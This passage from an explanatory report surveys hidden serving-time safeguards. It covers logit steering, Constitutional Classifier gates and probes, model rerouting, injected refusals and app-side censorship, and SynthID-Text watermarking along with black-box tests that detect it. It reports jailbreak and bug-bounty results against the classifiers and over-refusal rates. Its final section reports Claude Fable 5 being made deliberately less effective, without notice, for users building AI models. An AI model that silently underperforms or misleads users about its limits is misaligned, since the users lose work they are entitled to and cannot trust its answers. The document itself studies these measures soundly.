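The drop in helpfulness from 50% to 45% is harder to interpret. It is close to the sampling error of about 3.5 points. The judging model also scored refusals as unhelpful even when the request was harmful, so some of the drop comes from refusals that a safety method should produce.

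Einbinder and colleagues also compared the filter with controlled decoding at roughly matched settings. On HH-RLHF, 6.5% of the filter's answers were harmful, against 9.5% for controlled decoding. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the rates were 6.5% for the filter, 20.5% for controlled decoding and 24% for the unmodified model. Controlled decoding ran at the weakest strength the paper tried, which may explain part of the gap. Across the full range of settings, the filter stayed closer to the original model's answers on PKU-SafeRLHF but offered no better trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

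### Lagrangian Reward Augmentation: setting a limit on average harm

All these methods have a strength or threshold that somebody must choose. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work it out from an explicit safety limit. Their method, LARA, uses one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. It combines the two scores as

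$$\text{score}=\text{helpfulness}-\lambda\cdot\text{harm}$$

The number λ sets how heavily harm counts against an answer. Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, while another scores 4 and −1. The first wins by 5 to 4 when λ is 0, but the second wins by 4.6 to 3.2 when λ is 0.6. To choose λ, Chittepu and colleagues generate 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and look for the value at which average harm just meets the limit. Raising λ never increases average harm, so a simple search finds this value quickly.

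The method is most exact when the software generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the best score. It is only a heuristic for steering individual tokens, because the correct weight for a token depends on every way the answer could continue. The same problem makes exact format constraints impractical. The limit also applies to the average across answers, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

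Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using 1,024 BeaverTails prompts for the Llama comparison. They report average harm scores, so the results do not show what share of answers was harmful. Choosing the best of 20 Llama drafts with no penalty for harm gave an average score of −3.50, where lower is safer. With the limit set at −4, LARA used a penalty weight of about 0.6 and reached −4.13. A limit of −4.5 required a weight of 17, and a limit of −5 could not be met because choosing between drafts cannot produce an answer safer than the safest draft.

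Choosing the best of 20 drafts gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that don't change the model's weights, but the model must write 20 answers for every one the user sees. Safe RLHF, which does change the weights by training the model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, did better. The methods that steered individual tokens made Llama less harmful but also less helpful than it was without steering, which supports the objection to constant steering.

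The results depend partly on which model judges the answers. When GPT-4o mini rated the answers chosen from 20 drafts, changing the penalty for harm made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o mini tending to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but the specialised models are also closely related to the ones LARA uses to choose answers, so they may overstate its benefits.

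### Unfamiliar prompts and commercial use

A method that passes its safety tests may fail on other kinds of prompts. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, tested activation steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The steered models largely kept refusing familiar harmful requests, but they became noticeably less safe when the prompts differed from those used to develop the steering, even when the steering was designed to preserve justified refusals. The study does not show that logit steering towards safety has the same flaw, because its mechanism and aim are different. Einbinder and colleagues did not test their filter against jailbreaks, and their calibration guarantee does not cover changes in the kinds of prompts people send.

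None of these papers reports that a provider uses logit steering for safety in a commercial product, and no provider is known to have confirmed doing so. Amazon's research site hosts *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, a paper on a safety method that acts during generation, but hosting the paper is not evidence that any Amazon product uses the method. The steering vectors that Anthropic listed for Claude Fable 5 act before the logits are computed, so they are not logit steering. Providers already change token probabilities to enforce formats, so they have much of the software needed to do it for safety. They could do so without announcing it, so the lack of confirmation is not evidence either way.

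Users would be unlikely to notice these methods, because a refusal produced by steering can read exactly like one learned in training, and a filtered answer can read like any other. Researchers with open models can run the same prompts with steering on and off, but someone testing a commercial API usually sees only one version, so a low rate of harmful answers could come from training, steering or both.

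## Classifiers that interrupt answers, and refusals written by the system

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose that they use classifier gates for safety. These gates stop an answer when the estimated risk of harm gets too high, without changing the token probabilities. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

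### Scoring an answer as it grows

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it. Both are language models fine-tuned largely on artificial examples. The examples are based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the guarded model may help with, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what it may not, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers to fit the rules, and the researchers varied these requests and answers by translating and paraphrasing them. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

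After each token, the output classifier estimates

$$h_t=\Pr\big(\text{the complete answer is harmful}\mid Y_{1:t}\big)$$

where $Y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens of the answer. If $h_t$ goes above a threshold, the software ends the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.86. The answer ends at the fourth token. This estimate is roughly the reverse of the value function in value-filtered decoding, which gives the probability that the finished answer will be safe. Value-filtered decoding would look for a different fourth token, whereas the gate gives up on the answer.

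The team gave each training example a single label and trained the classifier to predict it from the text up to each position. Early in training, the estimate at each position counted separately. The team then gradually shifted to using the highest estimate so far, because in use a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer, and lower estimates afterwards cannot restore it. A long harmless answer therefore gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake than a short one does.

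Checking an answer during generation lets people read it as it appears, without waiting for a final check, but they keep whatever arrived before the answer was cut off. How much they receive depends on the surrounding software as well as the classifier. During Anthropic's tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Results of the first version

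Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and it is easy to mix up the results.

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to jailbreak the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten weapons-related questions. No submission got all ten answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product.

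The improved version used smaller classifiers, many more harmless examples and new thresholds. Automatically generated jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions succeeded 86% of the time against safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

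A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. The rise was larger for questions about chemistry, so it affects chemists and students more than other users. The 0.38-point figure applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

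The results of the long human test therefore apply to a system that was too strict to release, and the system with the low refusal rate had faced only automated attacks. Anthropic reported in a later summary that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### A cheap probe, then a larger classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system cheaper and harder to fool. They first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless alone but plainly harmful next to the question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run.

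Putting a smaller model in front of the larger classifier greatly reduced the compute needed. The smaller model screened every exchange and passed on only the 10% or so that it flagged. This screening accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected most of the negative examples.

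The final design replaces the small model with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. At each token, the probe multiplies each of the model's internal values by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r_t=w\cdot\psi_t+b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of internal values, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores mean a higher probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or about 21,000 times as many.

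A single odd token can produce a high score, so the software uses a running average of recent scores. Training gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. A harmful answer often opens with harmless sentences, and this weighting keeps the probe from learning to give those sentences high scores.

If the averaged score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange. The software then combines the two scores:

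$$r_{\text{final}}=0.55\,r_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,r_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm, so the larger classifier can clear an exchange that the probe scored as suspicious. Combining the scores also works better than using either alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% of it, so about 99% of the escalated exchanges passed the final check.

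The table compares the four designs. A weakness counts as serious if a single attack got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Cost of the classifiers (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
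| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found no universal jailbreak and only one serious weakness, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The plausible range is from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which includes the rates of all the other designs.

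Anthropic also describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%, but the two rates come from different classifiers, guarded models and samples of traffic. The final design's refusal rate was about a third lower than the rebuilt first design's, but higher than those of both intermediate designs. The probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

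### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare, and this limits what any classifier can achieve. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

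$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate.

Detecting every harmful request would barely raise precision, because it would add only five correct flags. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise precision to about 16%. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500.

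It helps to let the probe escalate exchanges without refusing them, because most of its mistakes then use only a little extra computation and the user never notices them. At the rates Anthropic measured, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations but only 500 refusals. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all traffic.

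OpenAI has published precision figures for a gate it built for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content is harmful or close enough to need restricting. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI reports the reasoning model's results on a deliberately difficult set of examples labelled by cybersecurity experts. The reasoning model caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the answers that it should have flagged. Its precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for answers, so about three in four of the answers it flagged did not belong in the restricted categories.

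Precision on real traffic could be higher, because ordinary conversations contain fewer borderline cases, or lower, because they also contain far fewer harmful ones. OpenAI says it chose to catch as much harmful content as possible and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work. Testers still found six universal jailbreaks for the reasoning model in 1,375 hours.

### Rewinding and generating again

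Stopping an answer also discards the harmless part of it, and a wrong flag leaves the user with nothing useful. *CARE*, the experimental system from Hu and colleagues, can continue the answer instead because it holds text in a hidden 40-token buffer. A separate guard model checks the text every 20 tokens, and the system can erase and refill the buffer up to five times.

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of filling the gap. The simplest is to sample again from the unchanged model. Another steers the logits away from the choices of an "uncensored" model. They recommend introspection, in which the model reads its own draft and writes a short self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and the answer continues from there.

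They tested these methods with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on the BeaverTails prompts. Without protection, about 12.3% of its answers were harmful. The quality score in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to one of its own. The wait is the average number of tokens generated while the user waits for text, including the first 40.

| How the system refills the buffer | Harmful answers | Quality score | Wait in tokens |
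|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling again | 10.1% | 58.3 | 66 |
| Logit steering | 4.6% | 49.6 | 58 |
| Introspection | 4.5% | 56.0 | 57 |

Rewinding makes logit steering far less damaging. Applying the same steering to every token of every answer still left 6.6% of answers harmful and reduced the quality score almost to zero. Larger buffers improved safety further but gradually lowered quality. With an average wait of about 120 tokens, introspection reduced harmful answers to about 1%.

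Sampling again helped surprisingly little. A likely reason is that the system can only take back the last 40 tokens. If the text before that has already agreed to a harmful request, most new continuations will also comply.

#### What resampling does to the probabilities

The effect is easiest to calculate when a system discards whole drafts and nobody has seen any of the text. If the system keeps trying until a gate accepts a draft, the probability of serving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

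$$P_{\text{served}}(y\mid x)=\frac{P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}P_{\text{model}}(y'\mid x)\,a(x,y')}$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the chance that the gate accepts the answer. The sum in the denominator is the chance that any one draft passes. This is the general steering formula applied to whole answers, with the logarithm of the acceptance chance as the steering term.

Suppose a model answers a question in detail 70% of the time, gives a cautious partial answer 20% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. The gate rejects every detailed answer and accepts half the partial answers and all the refusals. Partial answers and refusals that pass the gate each make up 10% of the model's original outputs, so users get each of them half the time. Refusals are now five times as common, although the model wrote all of them.

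Only one in five drafts passes, so the system needs five drafts per answer on average. If it stops after five, about a third of requests end without an acceptable draft, and the provider has to serve something else.

A user might notice a delay caused by the extra drafts, or in a system like *CARE*, a pause partway through the answer. Answers to repeated requests may also look unusually alike, because the varied, detailed answers have disappeared and refusals tend to use the same few phrases. Neither sign is proof, since busy servers also cause delays, and a low temperature or safety training can also make answers uniform.

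Hu and colleagues describe the process as "invisible to the end-user". That description fits plain resampling better than the introspection they recommend, which puts an apology into the visible answer. A reader would see the model change course mid-answer but could not tell that another system had prompted it to.

As with logit steering, an evaluator who receives only the served answers measures the model and the safeguard together.

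### Refusals that the model did not choose

In resampling, the model writes the refusal, while in refusal injection the serving system writes some or all of it. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, the safety method hosted on Amazon's research site, inserts only the first words of the refusal.

Before the model answers, the software calculates, without changing the model's weights, how they would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply to the prompt, and does the same for "Sorry". It compares the two patterns of change with those for a small set of known harmful prompts, and flags the new prompt only if both are similar enough. If the prompt is flagged, the software starts the answer with "Sorry, I can't" and the model continues from there. Temperature and top-p don't affect these words because the software does not draw them at random. This guarantees only the opening, and *SafeDecoding*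 showed that a model can begin with a refusal and then comply.

The paper's abstract reports 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, an earlier detector that relies on "Sure" alone. The detailed results are mixed. On XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the false-positive rate fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, but the share of harmful prompts missed rose from 5% to 9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, the false-positive rate rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, while the share of harmful prompts missed fell from 34% to 27%.

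The method delays the first word by about 15 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice. The model also finishes the sentence in its own style, so the refusal reads like one it learned in training.

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through an answer, and the app displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation of sexual harassment.

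The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which suggests that the block was in the app's software and not in the model. The pattern also looks more like a list of forbidden names than a classifier's estimate of harm. In early December, after users had spent days guessing at the cause, OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and the name began to work again.

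In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched it write answers about Chinese politics and then erase them. In a case the Guardian reported, a user asked whether free speech was a legitimate right in China. The app showed the model's reasoning, which mentioned the crackdown on protests in Hong Kong, and began an answer. It then removed the text and displayed a message suggesting a chat about maths, coding or logic.

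Anyone watching the screen could see the answer disappear, but an evaluation that saved only the final text would have recorded what looked like an ordinary refusal. DeepSeek had also published the model's weights, and copies running on other companies' servers did not erase answers this way. Those copies could still avoid the same subjects because of their training, so testing the app and testing the weights measured different kinds of censorship.

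### Passing the conversation to another model

A provider can also respond to a flag by changing which model answers, as Anthropic does with some requests to Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI said it was doing this because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

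Later that month OpenAI began testing the system, and some users of GPT-4o, an older model with a devoted following, reacted strongly. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained that the system chose a model separately for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked. He said switching could happen when conversations "touch on sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress.

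OpenAI had announced publicly that ChatGPT could switch models for sensitive topics, but a user during a conversation had to suspect a switch and ask about it to find out. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that the model could change without the user noticing. A researcher who selected GPT-4o in ChatGPT to study how it responds to distress might have collected some answers from GPT-5.

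OpenAI also says that in rare, high-risk situations ChatGPT can use "safety summaries", which are short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. A test on a new account would miss their effect.

OpenAI also used rerouting to address cybersecurity risks in Codex, its coding agent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on OpenAI's risk scale (Fortune, 2026). In the model's system card, OpenAI said it would use the results of its two-part monitor for "routing some high-risk traffic to less capable models". On its page about Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted security professionals, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might affect people doing legitimate security work.

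Despite these notices, a developer asked on Hacker News a week after the release why Codex had suddenly become slower and felt very different (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). The developer had turned on detailed logs, which showed that GPT-5.2 was answering but not what had caused the switch. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers, recommends checking the same model field after a suspected false positive.

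OpenAI's newer notices appear while the user waits. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a check can delay an answer in ChatGPT, Codex or the API, and that the product may then withhold it. It adds that a notice does not in itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. In an earlier version of the page, OpenAI listed the messages users might see. These included a message that the content can't be shown, and another that the checks may take extra time, in which case users could choose to retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. The account's recent activity, as well as the request, can affect whether a message appears.

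### What an API reports when it stops an answer

A program that calls an API relies on labels and error codes to detect interruptions that a person would see as a pause or a vanishing paragraph. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the API models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity. If a customer's traffic looks suspicious often enough, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access to these models, and further requests return the error code `cyber_policy`. The suspension can apply to the customer's whole organisation unless its software gives each end user a separate identifier. OpenAI also blocks individual requests, with the same error code, for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

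In an evaluation, a long series of security questions could trigger a suspension partway through, after which even harmless questions to the affected models would fail. A researcher who counted every error as a refusal would then overstate how often the system refuses questions because of their content. OpenAI also says that its API safeguards differ from those in Codex, so results from one may not apply to the other.

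| API and event | What the developer receives | What the signal identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the model or a classifier refuses | A "refusal" label, before any output or partway through | A separate field names the classifier if one stopped the answer |
| OpenAI: the model refuses a request for structured output | Refusal text in its own field | That the text is a refusal and not data in the requested format |
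| OpenAI: a safeguard blocks one cybersecurity request | The error code `cyber_policy`, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer | The policy area, but the code alone does not distinguish a blocked request from a suspension |
| OpenAI: access is suspended after repeated flags | The error code `cyber_policy` on further requests | The policy area, but not which earlier requests led to the suspension |

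## SynthID-Text: a watermark added through the choice of tokens

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of tokens that readers can't see but someone with a secret key can test for. It lets a company check later whether its model probably produced a text. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in its chatbot Gemini, the best-documented case of a provider changing token choices throughout a mass-market product. Google announced in May 2024 that text from the Gemini app and website would carry the watermark (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024). Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* that October.

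### A tournament between tokens

SynthID-Text replaces the sampler's usual random draw with tournament sampling. *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on a related watermark, describes the procedure step by step. Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* illustrates it with the sentence "my favorite tropical fruit is …". Suppose the model gives "mango" a probability of 0.5, "banana" 0.3 and "papaya" 0.2, and the tournament has two rounds.

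1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens of the text (four by default) to make a seed, a number that determines everything a random number generator then produces. From the seed, it gives each token a score for each round. In the simplest version, every score is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Say mango gets 0 in the first round and 1 in the second, banana gets 1 in both, and papaya gets 1 and then 0.
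2. The software draws four candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can come up more than once, so the candidates might be mango, banana, mango and papaya.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the higher score wins. In the first round, banana beats one mango and papaya beats the other. In the second, banana beats papaya and becomes the next token. Chance decides any ties.

Each extra round doubles the number of candidates, and thirty rounds would need more than a billion. The software can instead calculate the effect of each round directly:

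$$P_{\text{new}}(v)=P(v)\,\big(1+g(v)-G\big)$$

Here $g(v)$ is the token's score in that round, and $G$ is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. In the first round, $G$ is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so mango falls to 0.25 while banana rises to 0.45 and papaya to 0.30. The second round starts from these new values and gives mango 0.325, banana 0.585 and papaya 0.09. Banana's probability is now almost twice the 0.3 that the model originally gave it. This is a form of logit steering in which the scores don't depend on what the words mean.

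When only one token makes sense, the tournament has almost no effect on which token is chosen. For example, one round can't lower a token's probability from 0.99 to below 0.98. The watermark is therefore weaker in factual answers, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, and in passages of code that must be exact.

To test a text, the key holder recomputes each token's score from the key and the tokens before it. The simplest test, which *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) sets out formally, averages these scores. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should average more because tokens with high scores win tournaments. The test is much more reliable on longer texts. With one score per token, about one unmarked text in 35 would average 0.6 or more over 100 tokens, but only about one in 25,000 would over 400 tokens.

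### What "non-distortionary" means

Google's method can run in a non-distortionary form, which means that it preserves the model's probabilities on average over all possible seeds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P_{\text{served}}(v\mid r)\big]=P_{\text{model}}(v)$$

The seed is $r$, and $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over its possible values. This follows from the round formula. Each token is as likely to score 0 as 1, so $g(v)$ and $G$ both average one half. They cancel, and the token keeps its original probability on average. Banana gains probability with some seeds and loses the same amount overall with others.

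For any one seed, however, the probabilities change. If a provider keeps the same key, the same few preceding tokens always produce the same seed, so in the example banana would have a probability of 0.585 every time it followed those tokens.

Repeated phrases within an answer would also reuse a seed and create a pattern. SynthID-Text prevents this by turning the watermark off when the preceding tokens have already occurred. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the resulting theorem that the guarantee covers K complete answers taken together, where K is the number of answers over which the software stores earlier contexts. The default is K = 1. If the key is secret and the scores behave like truly random numbers, a single answer then contains no evidence of whether it is watermarked, but a collection of answers can contain such evidence.

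### The experiment on 20 million responses

Before publishing the method, Google DeepMind tested it during normal use of Gemini. The system randomly sent users' requests to either the regular model or a watermarked one, for about 20 million responses in all. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two in how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Random assignment and the very large sample make this strong evidence that the watermark did not noticeably change users' overall satisfaction. For example, if 1% of unwatermarked answers received a thumbs-up, a fall to 0.9% with the watermark would have been easy to detect. An average over all kinds of requests could still hide a small loss in one area, such as poetry.

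The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether people can notice the watermark, because users rated each answer without a second version to compare it with. Google DeepMind also ran a smaller study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side. Their ratings showed no significant difference in qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and grammar, but they too were judging quality rather than trying to identify the watermarked text.

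In 2026, the software engineer Goedecke tested whether people can pick out watermarked text, and reported the results in *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*. Each of the ten questions in an online quiz had three answers from an open Qwen model, one of them marked with SynthID-Text. Random guessing would give an average score of 3.33. The first 278 participants averaged 3.92, but the marked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose A would have scored 6. After Goedecke reshuffled the options, 73 people averaged 3.4. The average was later 3.44 over about 4,700 responses.

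With that many responses, 3.44 is too far above 3.33 to be luck alone. Goedecke attributes the difference to some people still choosing A throughout, which now gave a score of 4. If about one participant in six did so, that would account for the whole gap. The quiz was informal and anyone could have submitted false scores, but the result matches what the mathematics predicts for people reading single answers without the key.

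### Looking for a watermark without the key

Someone who can query a model thousands of times has a better chance of detecting a watermark than a reader does. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents tests for the three most prominent families of watermark. The tests need only the text of the model's answers, not its probabilities or sampling settings.

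Red-green watermarks use the key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two lists, and raise the logits of the tokens in the "green" list. The test for this kind of watermark asks the model to complete a sentence with one of four fruits, chosen at random. The sentence has one of ten openings, such as "I bought", followed by one of nine digits repeated several times. A model without a watermark may prefer one fruit, but the digit should have little effect on that preference. Changing the digit in a watermarked model's prompt changes the green list, so the preference shifts in the same way whatever the opening.

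Fixed-sampling watermarks take their random numbers from a secret list of limited length, starting at a random place in it, so the same prompt can produce only as many different answers as the list has starting places. The test sends one open-ended prompt 1,000 times and counts the distinct answers. An ordinary model should give about 1,000, while a watermarked model whose list has 256 starting places would give about 251.

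Cache-augmented watermarks switch off when the preceding tokens are already stored in a cache. To test for one, the tester asks the model to repeat a rare string and then choose between two fruits. After the first request the string is in the cache, so further requests show the model's preference without the watermark. The tester then repeats the question with the cache cleared, by waiting or using other accounts, and checks whether the preference changes.

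The tests were reliable on open models, with some exceptions. On Qwen2-7B, for example, the red-green test typically missed the watermark in two of eight configurations. Gloaguen and colleagues also ran all three tests on commercial models in 2024. The last three columns of the table show p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the model has no watermark of the type tested. A value below 0.05 would count as evidence of that type of watermark.

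| Watermark family | Queries | Estimated cost | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | At least 9,000 | Under $3 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-sampling | About 1,000 | Under $0.30 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache-augmented | About 150 | Under $0.10 | 0.51 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

None of the nine results is evidence of a watermark, but a provider could still have used a watermarking method outside these families.

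Gloaguen and colleagues' test for red-green watermarks also detects SynthID-Text, which became public after the first version of their paper. The test relies on scores that stay the same for a given set of preceding tokens, and SynthID-Text's tournament scores do, although they are more complicated than two lists. When Gloaguen and colleagues added the watermark to Gemma-7B, an open Google model, the median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000. The tester has to know exactly how many preceding tokens the watermark uses, because if the test's repeated string of digits is too long, SynthID-Text treats it as a repeated context and stops watermarking. On simpler red-green watermarks, finding that number took another 5,000 queries.

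*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, December 2024) reported no reliable evidence of a watermark on the Gemini 1.5 API. This agreed with Google's statement at the time that only the Gemini app and website had it. The researchers' test could detect the watermark in principle, but they did not run it on the app or website because neither is suited to thousands of nearly identical requests. They suggest that a larger K would make detection harder, but might also make the watermark less effective and require more computation.

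### Announced in general, invisible in each answer

Google's public information about where the watermark is active has since become harder to follow. In 2026 a developer asked on Google's forum whether text from the Gemini API had the watermark (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*). The developer had found no mention of one in the headers or data of a live response. The first person to reply wrote that API text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. After checking with colleagues, the same person wrote that text from the API and from Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, did have the watermark.

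Other developers asked when this had started. Someone replying on Google's behalf later said that the company does not publish activation dates for individual models or report the watermark in API responses. They added that no public tool can check text from the hosted API. The public checker described in Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* accepts images, video and audio.

Google has announced that it watermarks text, but a person reading a particular Gemini answer cannot perceive the watermark or confirm that it is there. Users who missed the announcement would have no reason to suspect a watermark.

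Other providers have adopted watermarks in response to an EU duty to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models. The company said it would apply the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. It describes the pattern as undetectable to the reader. That is fair for someone reading one answer, but the results on Gemma-7B show that someone who can send thousands of requests may be able to detect it.

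OpenAI's watermarking system, textGrain, covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can turn it on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Whether ChatGPT's answer to a question is watermarked could therefore depend on the user's location.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives more detail than Google by listing the models that carry the watermark, which now include many older ones. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to some businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. If two researchers test one of these models with different settings, the watermark could therefore appear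 in only one set of results.

This should matter little for most evaluations. A benchmark with hundreds of questions involves many different seeds, and their effects largely cancel out. The risk is greater when a researcher asks one question many times to estimate how often a model gives a particular short answer. In the fruit example, the model would answer "mango" 50% of the time without the watermark but 32.5% of the time with it. Collecting more answers would not correct the error, because the same preceding tokens would produce the same seed each time. Rewording the question might not help either if the answer still began with the same few words. The researcher would need to vary the tokens immediately before the choice or use a copy of the model without the watermark.

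## Claude Fable 5: limits that affected users were not shown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It wrote in the model's 319-page system card that Fable 5 would be deliberately less effective when people asked for help building frontier AI models. Anthropic would not notify these users. Like Google's watermark, the change would be invisible in any one answer, but Google designed its watermark to leave the quality of answers unchanged. On 10 June, after widespread protest, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It revised the system card on 11 June, but several writers had already quoted the original.

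### The original announcement

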